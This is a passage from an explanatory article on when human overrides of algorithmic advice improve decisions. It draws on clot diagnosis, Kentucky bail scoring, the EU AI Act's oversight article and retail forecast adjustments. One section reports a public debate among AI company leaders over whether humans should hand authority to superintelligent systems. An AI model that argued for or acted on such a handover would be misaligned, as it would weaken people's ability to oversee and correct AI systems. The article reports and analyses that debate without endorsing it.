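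Amin and colleagues use the model to work out when AI advice helps someone who makes this mistake. With little overlap, even a weak AI improves the person's decisions. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes those decisions worse, and only a stronger one helps. With high overlap, combining is never the best option, so an organisation should rely on the person until the AI is good enough to replace them. Someone who weighted the advice correctly would never make worse decisions because of it.

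### Why yes-or-no decisions are harder

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that almost no rule for combining two opinions on a yes-or-no question is safe. Averaging the probabilities and answering "clot" if the result is above 50% is one of the unsafe rules.

Peng and colleagues assume that each judge's probabilities are calibrated, so that 80% of the patients to whom a judge gives 80% do have a clot. A combination rule turns the judges' probabilities into a yes or a no, always the same one for the same probabilities. It uses no other information about the patients or about how the two judges' errors are related. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, whatever the mix of cases, it gets at least as many right as the less accurate judge. They show that the only rules that meet this low standard follow the same judge every time,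 except when another judge is completely certain. A rule can also break that judge's 50–50 ties, as long as it always breaks them the same way. This excludes averaging, majority voting and following whoever is more confident.

A construction from their proof shows how averaging can fail. Suppose the system and the doctor assess 34 patients:

| Patients | Clot? | System's probability | Doctor's probability | Average |
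| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | No | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | No | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% | 70% |

The system and the doctor are both calibrated. The system gives 15 patients an 80% chance of a clot, and 12 of them have one. It gives five patients a 40% chance, and two of them have one. The same is true of the doctor. Each is right about 29 patients. Averaging their estimates predicts a clot for every patient and is right about 28, one fewer than either alone.

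Averaging fails on the six patients without a clot. In this group, 80% from one judge and 40% from the other always means there is no clot, even though the pair looks like moderate evidence for one. Someone with records of how the two judges' probabilities go together could get all 34 patients right, but that pattern is not visible from either judge's calibration.

The general proof works similarly. If a rule doesn't always follow the same judge, then for each judge there are some probabilities at which the rule goes against them. Peng and colleagues invent patients with those probabilities for whom the rule's answer is wrong. To keep every judge calibrated, they then add patients whom one judge is unsure about and another classifies with certainty, as in the lower rows of the table. The rule does worse than every judge on the combined set of patients.

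The theorem means that calibration alone can't guarantee that averaging will succeed, though it may still work in a particular hospital. To find out, the hospital needs evidence about how the two judges perform together, such as a doctor's override success rate.

Knowing that the judges' errors are independent would also help. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, so a judge working alone should always answer "no disease". If their errors are independent, two flags raise it to 83%, and the combined answer should be "disease". But if they raise the same false alarms, the second flag doesn't raise the probability any further.

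### The exception for obvious errors

It is safe to override the usual judge when another calibrated judge is certain, because a calibrated judge who gives 0% or 100% is always right. In the example, following the system unless the doctor gives 0% or 100% would get 31 patients right, since she would correct its mistake about the two patients in the last row.

Being 95% sure that a patient has a clot isn't enough reason for the doctor to override the system. If her estimates are calibrated, about five of every 100 patients to whom she gives a 95% chance of a clot don't have one. Those five could be the very patients about whom the system disagrees with her, so her 95% could be badly wrong for the cases in which she would override it.

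Peng and colleagues suggest making one judge mainly responsible and having the other correct only obvious mistakes. This is close to Meehl's advice about broken legs. Every doctor is sometimes wrong when she feels certain, so in practice the guarantee is only approximate. It holds best when she can check the fact, such as the name on the scan, and least when she only has a strong feeling about the diagnosis.

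### Why the theorem does not rule out averaging numbers

The theorem counts right and wrong answers, whereas the weighting formula measures squared error, which shrinks as an estimate gets closer to the truth. The three patients in the first row have no clot, so averaging improves on the system's estimate by lowering it from 80% to 60%. But 60% is still above the threshold, so the yes-or-no answer is still wrong, and averaging has also changed the doctor's correct "no" to a "yes".

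Across all 34 patients, averaging the two judgements cuts the mean squared error from 0.106 for either judge alone to 0.081, even though it gets one more answer wrong. Peng and colleagues note that averaging is always reliable in this sense. The squared error of the average never exceeds the average of the two squared errors, so it never exceeds the larger one.

Avoiding the worse judge's result is a much weaker guarantee than beating the better judge. To reduce the error from 8 to 7.5, the hospital had to know both error sizes and the correlation. The theorem assumes that nobody has such information.

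### How people weight a system's advice

Few people calculate a weight, and many seem to use roughly the same one for every case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naïve advice weighting. This is a mistake when the person has private information in only some cases.

Suppose a system predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas and 100 hats. The manager knows about an umbrella promotion that the system did not account for and correctly expects it to add 60 sales, so she estimates 160. She has no extra information about hats, but 140 feels right to her. If she averages her estimates with the system's, she will predict 130 umbrellas and 120 hats, following the system too closely on umbrellas and not closely enough on hats. Predicting 160 and 100 would make better use of what she knows.

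In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, participants learned which facts the algorithm used, though not how it used them. This helped them tell when to depart from its predictions, and their error fell by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, which cut the error by 34%. Hall would have someone treat an analyst expert the same way, starting from the expert's figure and changing it only for evidence the expert lacks.

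People also overrate their own information. In a fact-checking study, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that when people responded too little to confident AI predictions, it was mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much, not because they trusted the AI too little. Showing users their own accuracy may therefore help more than telling them the system's.

Because people combine advice badly, choosing one judge for each case can work better. The 2023 version of the radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists' mistakes can be corrected, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that a similar policy was best for fact-checking, with the AI deciding the cases it was confident about and people deciding the uncertain ones.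 Showing people the AI's predictions on those uncertain cases added a negligible amount to the benefit of dividing the work.

### Choosing by confidence

Dividing the work this way requires a good signal of which judge to choose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested several rules for making this choice on questions about factual knowledge, long documents and deception. One rule used the human answer only if human confidence was above one threshold and the AI's was below another. The researchers first adjusted both confidence measures to match past accuracy.

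On 952 test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of a few lay people was right 49.9% of the time. The best rules for choosing between them reached 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78%. The rules achieved very little of that possible gain because the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

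Those tasks were also where people had distinctive strengths. In one set, they noticed attempts at social manipulation that the AI missed, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. The type of problem may therefore be a better guide than reported confidence when choosing whose judgement to follow. Experts might have done better than lay people, and newer models have overtaken GPT-5-mini, which is a small model.

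### Combining judgments when one judge is unproven

People often have to use a new model before anyone knows how accurate it is on their task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person in this position can be sure of benefiting from the model's predictions. The person knows their own accuracy and can easily collect the model's predictions and compare them with their own. But they don't know how closely the model's predictions follow the truth, only that the relationship has at least some minimum strength.

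If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the person can always improve their estimate with a small adjustment. They work out what they would expect the AI to predict given their own estimate, then raise that estimate slightly if the AI's actual prediction is higher than expected, or lower it slightly if the prediction is lower. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, this adjustment is guaranteed to help only when the AI's minimum accuracy and the person's own error are large enough to offset the overlap in their errors.

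The same reasoning applies to a hospital that knows its system's accuracy but not the doctor's. If the doctor's errors are unrelated to the system's, giving her estimate some small weight will help, provided there is a limit to how inaccurate she could be. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5 and the system's typical error is 8, giving her estimate positive weight helps only if her typical error is below 16.

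Byun and Wilder found that the correlation between people's errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. At 0.96, a weighted average should give the weaker forecaster positive weight only if its typical error is no more than about 4% larger than the stronger one's. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because chance events surprise everyone. If two forecasters both give 50% for a coin toss, they will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

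The researchers also tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Asking it to take a contrarian view lowered the correlation between the errors to 0.50 on ForecastBench and from 0.22 to −0.34 on the social science experiments, the only case in which an instruction made the correlation negative. The contrarian forecasts of those experiments were less accurate on their own than the ordinary ones, but combining them with the human forecasts reduced the mean squared error by 6.5%, compared with 2.7% for the ordinary forecasts.

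## Unequal costs, values and responsibility

A patient sent home with a missed clot may die, while a patient who takes a blood thinner needlessly runs a much smaller risk, from bleeding. Counting right answers gives these two errors equal weight, so the person or system that is right more often can still make worse decisions.

The doctor and her system disagreed about 100 patients, and she was right about 20 of them. If she suspected a clot each time and the system did not, following the system would miss 20 clots, and following her would treat 80 people who have no clot. If a missed clot does five times as much harm as a needless treatment, the 20 missed clots would do as much harm as 100 needless treatments, more than the 80 that following her would cause. The hospital would do better to act on her suspicion every time, even though it is wrong in four cases out of five.

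### The decision threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a clot, *M* the harm of missing one, and *F* the harm of a false alarm, with both harms measured against the correct decision. Then

expected harm of treating = (1 − *p*) × *F*

expected harm of not treating = *p* × *M*

Treating is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

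The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability at which the best action changes. If a missed clot is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 5) = 1/6, or about 17%. In the 100 disagreements, 20% of the patients had a clot, just above the threshold.

How often an override has to be right also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. When both errors are equally harmful, more than half of a person's overrides must be right. With a threshold of 1/6, overriding "no clot" does more good than harm if the doctor is right more than one time in six, but overriding "clot" does so only if she is right more than five times in six, because each mistake leaves a clot untreated.

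These figures assume that the system gives the more likely answer, "clot" or "no clot". If it also reports probabilities, the hospital can set it to recommend treatment when the probability of a clot is above 1/6, and it will then flag many of the 100 patients itself. A doctor who then overrides "no clot" because missed clots are dangerous counts that danger twice. To override, she needs evidence that this patient's probability of a clot is above 1/6.

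The doctor can still object that the threshold is wrong for a particular patient. A system that recommends further tests above 5% implicitly treats a missed clot as 19 times as harmful as a needless test, since 1 ÷ (1 + 19) = 5%. The ratio may be much higher for a patient who lives alone, three hours from a hospital. The doctor doesn't need to know it exactly. If the probability of a clot is 4%, testing is right for any ratio above 24.

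### What a second opinion is worth

New information about a patient improves a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. With a threshold of 1/6, a test result that lowers the probability from 40% to 25% leaves treatment as the better choice. A smaller drop, from 20% to 10%, reverses the decision. At 10%, the expected harm is equivalent to 0.9 false alarms with treatment and 0.5 without it, so not treating reduces expected harm by 0.4.

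Shah and colleagues, who measured what radiologists knew beyond an AI model's output, use this reasoning to put a value on consulting a person. Suppose the system gives a 20% chance of a clot and recommends treatment. The hospital could ask a radiologist, who is equally likely to raise the probability to 30% or lower it to 10%. The patient still gets the treatment at 30%, but at 10% the hospital cancels it and saves 0.4. The consultation therefore saves 0.2 on average and is worthwhile if the radiologist's time costs less than that.

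If the system's estimate had started at 40% and the radiologist were equally likely to move it to 55% or 25%, the hospital would learn more about the patient. But it would treat the patient either way, so the consultation would have no value for this decision.

Shah and colleagues prove the general rule:

value of consulting a person = average of (expected harm of keeping the system's action − expected harm of the best action)

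Both harms are calculated after hearing the person, and the average covers everything the person might say. The researchers call the difference in brackets "boundary regret". The proof works because new information doesn't change the average harm of a fixed action. In the first example, treating has an expected harm of 0.8 before the consultation and either 0.7 or 0.9 afterwards, which still averages 0.8. The entire benefit must therefore come from cases where the hospital switches.

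They tested the idea on their five radiologists and 500 chest X-rays. With five conditions to diagnose, there were 25 radiologist-condition pairs. For each pair, they took the tenth of cases in which the radiologist's answer contradicted the model most strongly, and estimated whether hearing that answer would change the best action.

| Relative harm of errors | Threshold | Strongest disagreements with no estimated value | Combinations with any estimated value |
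| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 1/2 | 11.2% | 25 of 25 |
| A miss is five times as harmful | 1/6 | 28.3% | 25 of 25 |
| A false alarm is five times as harmful | 5/6 | 97.4% | 7 of 25 |

The radiologists, X-rays and model were the same in every row. In the last row, the model's probability was rarely near 5/6, and a radiologist's opinion seldom moved it that far. That row would suit a mild disease with a dangerous treatment. The second row is more realistic for most serious diseases, and most of the strong disagreements in that row had some value.

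The researchers also asked which cases a hospital should send to a radiologist if it can have only 10 in every 100 reviewed. With equal costs, reviewing 10 at random added about 4 correct decisions, reviewing the 10 closest to the threshold added about 7, and reviewing the 10 with the highest estimated boundary regret added about 9. Choosing the cases where the radiologist was expected to improve the prediction most, whether or not the action would change, was little better than choosing at random.

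A hospital can therefore get much of the benefit by reviewing cases near the threshold. But the model in this test was weak, since even randomly chosen reviews corrected many errors. A second opinion would usually add less to a system that outperforms its users. Reviewing cases near the threshold also won't catch confident mistakes. If a system puts a patient's risk at 2% when it is really 30%, the case looks too clear to need a review.

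### Disagreements about goals

A person can accept a system's probabilities and still object to its recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied this distinction in Kentucky, where judges decide whether defendants must post money bail to leave jail before trial. A checklist scored each defendant from 0 to 24 to predict the risk that they would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14.

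About 90% of cases fell below that cut-off, but judges had been granting such release in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The predictions were the same whichever cut-off the state chose. More data about defendants could not have settled the choice, because it depended on how bad it is to jail someone who would have returned to court, compared with releasing someone who would not.

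A system can also predict the wrong thing accurately. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that helped American health systems select patients for extra care, using predicted medical costs as a measure of need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem. If a nurse had overridden the algorithm to select a very sick patient with low costs, she would have helped the right person, but the override would have counted as a mistake if judged by how well it predicted costs.

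The doctor can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by asking whether she would still object if she were sure the system's probability was right. If she wouldn't, the dispute is about facts, and the system's record is evidence against her view. If she would, the system's accuracy doesn't settle the dispute, but she should work out what her choice implies. Treating a patient who has a 1% chance of a clot makes sense only if missing a clot is at least 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. If she wouldn't accept that ratio for similar patients, she probably doubts the prediction and is presenting that doubt as a difference in values.

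She also has to consider whose values should count. A patient who fears bleeding more than a clot may reasonably refuse treatment at a probability where most people would accept it. When the objection applies to everyone, as it did with the health-care algorithm, changing the system's target or cut-off is better than relying on overrides, which would make each patient's outcome depend on who is on duty.

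### Why people might keep authority over a more accurate system

Some arguments for human authority hold even when the system predicts better and has the right goal. For example, a defendant may object that they are losing their freedom because other people with similar records missed court. On a rights-based view, the defendant is entitled to have a person consider their circumstances and listen to their answer, even if this makes the decision less accurate on average.

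Lower accuracy also harms defendants, however, because a judge who predicts less well will jail more people who would have returned to court. Judges also generalise from earlier defendants, usually without keeping count. The argument most strongly supports a hearing where defendants can correct the record and mention facts the checklist leaves out. There is less support for letting a judge reweigh the same answers by instinct.

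People also need to know the reasons for a decision in order to challenge it. This favours human judgment over a model that nobody can interpret, but not over every system. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces Kentucky's whole 12-question checklist. A new charge while another case is pending adds seven points, and a previous felony conviction adds one. Any defendant could check that arithmetic. The judges made their decisions in a few minutes by phone, and the reason a judge gives may not be what drove the decision.

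Accountability is another reason to put a person in charge. Voters can remove a judge and a regulator can suspend a doctor, but neither penalty means anything to a machine. One reply is that the public can instead hold the people who chose the system and its cut-off responsible. Another is that blaming the person in charge is fair only if they had real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little power to prevent it.

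The argument from democratic control is about the combined effect of handing over many decisions. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, describe theories in which people who give up too many decisions lose the skills, institutions and political standing they would need to take them back. Each transfer might improve the decision and still add to that danger. Moon and Boudreaux note that no widely accepted way exists to measure how far this process has gone. The danger is a strong reason for the public to control which decisions machines make and what goals they pursue, but a much weaker reason for a judge to depart from a cut-off that an elected legislature has chosen.

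All four arguments are about who should have the final say, not whether a particular override is wise. A doctor can be entitled to overrule the system and still harm her patients by doing so on weak evidence.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over how much authority people should keep. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should, in many cases, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they decided less well. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual one a "terrible idea". According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic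 CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering free will, and distinguished AI that governs people from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. At the end of November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to their systems' intelligence, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In December, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements still suggested support for a handover. Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to a system that sets bail, because deciding who stays in jail is both a task and an act of government.

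### How blame affects reliance

Albright also used Kentucky's law as a natural experiment on why people follow recommendations. Judges could already hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high before the law, which did not change how officials calculated that risk. If recommendations mattered only because they conveyed predictions, the law's recommendation should have had no effect.

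Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those with a score of 13 were labelled moderate risk and recommended for release without money bail, while those with a score of 14 were labelled high risk and received no recommendation. After the law took effect, scoring 13 rather than 14 raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law, it raised the chance by 6.5 points, partly because of the different risk labels. The difference of 6.2 points is an increase of about 40% on the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who were released without money bail.

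Some judges may have ignored the risk labels until the law made them part of every decision. Allowing for this lowers the effect to between 30% and 40%. Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had a risk score of zero. Judges could already tell that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. McKay points out that a judge's mistake is visible only when a released defendant misses court or commits a crime. Nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Judges who fear criticism therefore have a reason to be too harsh, but after 2011 they could blame the legislature when a lenient decision went wrong.

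Suppose a judge thinks that jailing someone needlessly and releasing someone wrongly are equally bad. Under the threshold formula, the judge should set money bail when the risk is above 50%. If fear of blame makes a wrongful release four times as bad for the judge as a needless jailing, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%. If the recommendation makes it only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 33%. The judge will now release defendants whose risk is between 20% and 33%, despite learning nothing new about them.

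Albright did not measure blame directly, and other explanations are possible. The judges may have accepted the legislature's view of what bail is for. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The experiment is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing predictions, but weaker evidence about why this happens.

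Fear of blame can also discourage people from overriding a system. Albright describes a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained, among other things, that the bail did not fit the official risk assessment. Similarly, a doctor who expects more blame for a failed override than for following bad advice may follow the system even when the evidence is against it. Her hospital could easily mistake this caution for trust in the system. The hospital can reduce this pressure by judging both failed overrides and decisions to follow bad advice on what she knew at the time.

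### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European Union law requires that people be able to override AI systems it classes as high-risk, although the rule does not apply yet. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The safeguards must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting of use.

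As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

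*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these obligations. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, and probably to the hospital's diagnostic system as part of this group. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. However, if it is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

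Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives people the means to override a system but does not require anyone to show that their overrides improve decisions. It also mentions the danger of relying on a system too much but not the danger of rejecting good advice, which can do just as much harm. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) examined an earlier draft and found little in it about the overseers' own responsibilities. A separate article of the final Act requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

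In a 2022 paper, the public-policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that such policies can make matters worse, because the promise of oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable and shifts responsibility from the agency that adopted the system to the employee who failed to catch its mistake. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

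Green's criticism applies most strongly when a rule relies on people to catch a system's ordinary errors, because most of their overrides may be wrong. Letting people stop the system is easier to defend as protection against breakdowns. For example, a doctor doesn't need to be better than the system at diagnosing clots to notice that the scan has another patient's name on it.

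## Which adjustments improve a forecast or plan

Some of the best evidence on which overrides help comes from businesses. A company that forecasts sales of thousands of products learns the actual sales every week or month, whether or not anyone changed the system's figure, while a doctor may never learn whether an override was right.

At many large manufacturers and retailers, software forecasts demand from past sales, then planners raise or lower some of the figures, perhaps because a promotion is coming or a customer has left. Forecasters call these changes adjustments, and they are overrides of a number rather than a yes-or-no answer.

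### Four companies and 60,000 forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at a retailer and three manufacturers of drugs, food and household products. An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), dates the data to between 2003 and 2005. The forecasting software was simple by today's standards, and most of it used variants of exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight.

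Planners at the three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of forecasts, and on average this made them more accurate. The benefit came mainly from lowering forecasts:

| Manufacturers' adjustments | Number | Average error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Wrong direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |

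Upward adjustments slightly reduced the median error, measured as a percentage of actual sales, but a few were so far off that the average error rose by about 10 percentage points. Downward adjustments reduced the average error by about 20 points. Together, the adjustments reduced it by 3.6 points. If planners had made only the downward ones, the average error across the same forecasts would have fallen by about 9 points.

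Percentage error exaggerates the contrast between upward and downward adjustments, because upward adjustments can produce much larger errors. If 100 units sell, a low forecast can be off by at most 100%, but a forecast of 400 is off by 300%. However, upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, and that doesn't depend on how error is measured.

Larger adjustments were more likely to be in the right direction. Among upward adjustments, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%.

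An adjustment improves a forecast if it goes in the right direction and less than twice as far as it should. Suppose the software predicts 600 sales and actual sales are 700. Any adjusted forecast between 600 and 800 is closer to the truth than the original. Small adjustments in the right direction are therefore safer than large ones, which can overshoot.

The manufacturers' planners were good at choosing which forecasts to raise but raised them too far. The software's figures for these products were typically about 10% too low, and the adjusted figures were about 9% too high. The planners moved the forecasts nearly twice as far as necessary, almost to the point where an adjustment stops helping. When they lowered forecasts, they typically turned figures that were 14% too high into ones about 2% too low.

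### Optimism, noise and real knowledge

For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) also interviewed the planners and watched their meetings. They blame optimism for most of the bad upward adjustments. Planners often hear about a promotion from enthusiastic colleagues in sales or marketing, whereas few people have a reason to exaggerate the loss of a customer.

Promotions may instead have raised sales later than planners expected. If so, an upward adjustment that was wrong one month should usually have been right the next. But when planners followed a wrong-direction adjustment with an upward one, the second was also in the wrong direction 43% of the time.

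Planners also reacted to random movements in sales. Fildes and Goodwin found that people had a ready explanation for nearly every swing in a graph. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept making needless adjustments even though a display showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Planners at the companies may have made some small adjustments only to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts they see first, then get tired and approve the rest.

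Large adjustments may do better because planners are likely to make them only when they have good information, such as a confirmed order. Senior managers will notice a big change that goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. The researchers had no usable record of what planners knew, so they used the size of an adjustment as a stand-in for the quality of the information behind it.

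At the retailer, upward adjustments doubled the average error from 32% to 65%, partly because planners often entered the amount they wanted to stock instead of the sales they expected. If the software predicted sales of 500, a planner might enter 550 to reduce the risk of running out. That may be a sensible amount to stock, but it's a poor estimate of sales, and a colleague who mistakes it for one may add another safety margin. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, mention a 2024 study that found the same confusion. Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasting the most likely sales first, then allowing for the costs of having too much or too little stock. Similarly, a doctor estimates the probability of a clot before deciding whether it is high enough to justify treatment.

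### Newer data and better software

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially if they were large. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Instead, they seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or revealed little about future sales.

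The software in the 2009 study was easy to improve on. At the retailer, its forecasts were less accurate than repeating the last period's sales would have been. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines a stronger system, which used machine learning to predict each product's daily sales in each shop. The data cover 30 million forecasts for a large European grocer in 2019. Planners adjusted about 5% of them, and only half of the changes improved the forecast, according to *Trust the machine!*, a summary by Kühne Logistics University (KLU).

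One problem was that planners double counted information, adjusting forecasts for weather or discounts that the system had already taken into account. When they knew something the system could not, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, their chance of improving the forecast rose to more than 70%. Large downward adjustments were uncommon but usually accurate, while large upward ones were more common and often wrong. The size of an adjustment was therefore not a reliable sign of good information at this retailer.

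Planners respond to the quality of the software. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional model with an AI system. People made smaller adjustments as the system improved, which is a form of trust calibration. But they made larger adjustments after poor forecasts if those forecasts came from AI. This is closer to algorithm aversion, because people reacted more strongly to AI even when it performed identically to a traditional model.

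The time horizon may also matter. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a retail experiment in which people added most to AI forecasts when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low. They added least when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high, conditions in which planners would be most likely to mistake noise for a pattern.

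Software can now make some of the adjustments that used to require a planner. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a forecast of daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route, along with tools for looking up holidays and past sales. The original forecast showed sales continuing at their usual level through the Spring Festival of February 2026. The language model looked up sales around the festival in earlier years and lowered the forecast, which reduced the average error over the holiday from 263% of actual sales to 33%.

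The study covered a single holiday on one route and did not compare the language model with a human planner. A planner would probably have remembered the festival too, but knowing that a holiday is coming gives the planner no advantage over a system with calendar data.

### Two experiments in stocking shops

Accurate forecasts matter to a shop mainly because they affect profit. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, measured that effect at an American car-parts chain. The company's software recommended removing slow-selling products from particular shops. The chain's merchants, who decide what the shops stock, rejected more than half of the recommendations.

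The company followed the merchants' overrides in a randomly chosen set of shops and ignored them in the rest. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% in the trial, which lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of harm than a comparison between forecasts that planners chose to adjust and those they left alone.

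The merchants' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for new products, whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for established and declining products, which made up the vast majority. New products have little sales history for software to learn from, but merchants can ask suppliers about them, and interviews confirmed that the two often had such conversations. Manufacturers see demand for a new part before independent shops do, because a car's owner gets parts through a dealer while the car is under warranty. The trial didn't vary who had this information, so its role remains a well-supported guess.

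In a second experiment, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*) instead let merchants change the demand forecast before it went into an algorithm that decided how much to stock. This raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone. Merchants may do better when they contribute what they know about demand and let the software work out what to stock. However, no experiment has randomly assigned merchants to one kind of override or the other, and the two trials differed in other ways.

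Kesavan and colleagues show in an appendix when adjustments reduce the random part of a forecast's error. Variance measures how widely numbers spread, and covariance measures how two sets of numbers move together. Then

variance of final error = variance of software's error + variance of adjustments + 2 × covariance of software's error and adjustments

The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Adjustments also add variance, so they help only if the covariance is negative and its magnitude is more than half that variance. Even merchants with real information can make forecasts worse if they also make enough random changes.

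In this experiment, the adjustments had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the software's error of −2,065. They therefore added 2,361 to the variance of the error and removed about 4,130, twice the covariance. The ratio of 2,065 to 2,361 is 0.87, so for every 10 units the merchants moved a forecast, it needed to move almost 9 on average. Adjustments break even when that figure is 5, which is about where the manufacturers' planners were when they raised their forecasts.

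The gains were concentrated in a few products. Average squared error fell by more than half for growing products and hardly changed for established ones. About two-thirds of the total gain in profit came from the tenth of products that had earned the most in the previous year. Adjustments to some low-earning products reduced profit. A company could therefore keep most of the benefit by asking merchants to review only new products and the biggest earners.

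### Clearance prices at Zara

The fashion retailer Zara gives its managers similar discretion over prices. During end-of-season clearance sales, a manager in each country decides every week how far to mark down the remaining clothes. A system that recommends markdowns raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 trial, but when Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) used data from seven clearance sales to find out why.

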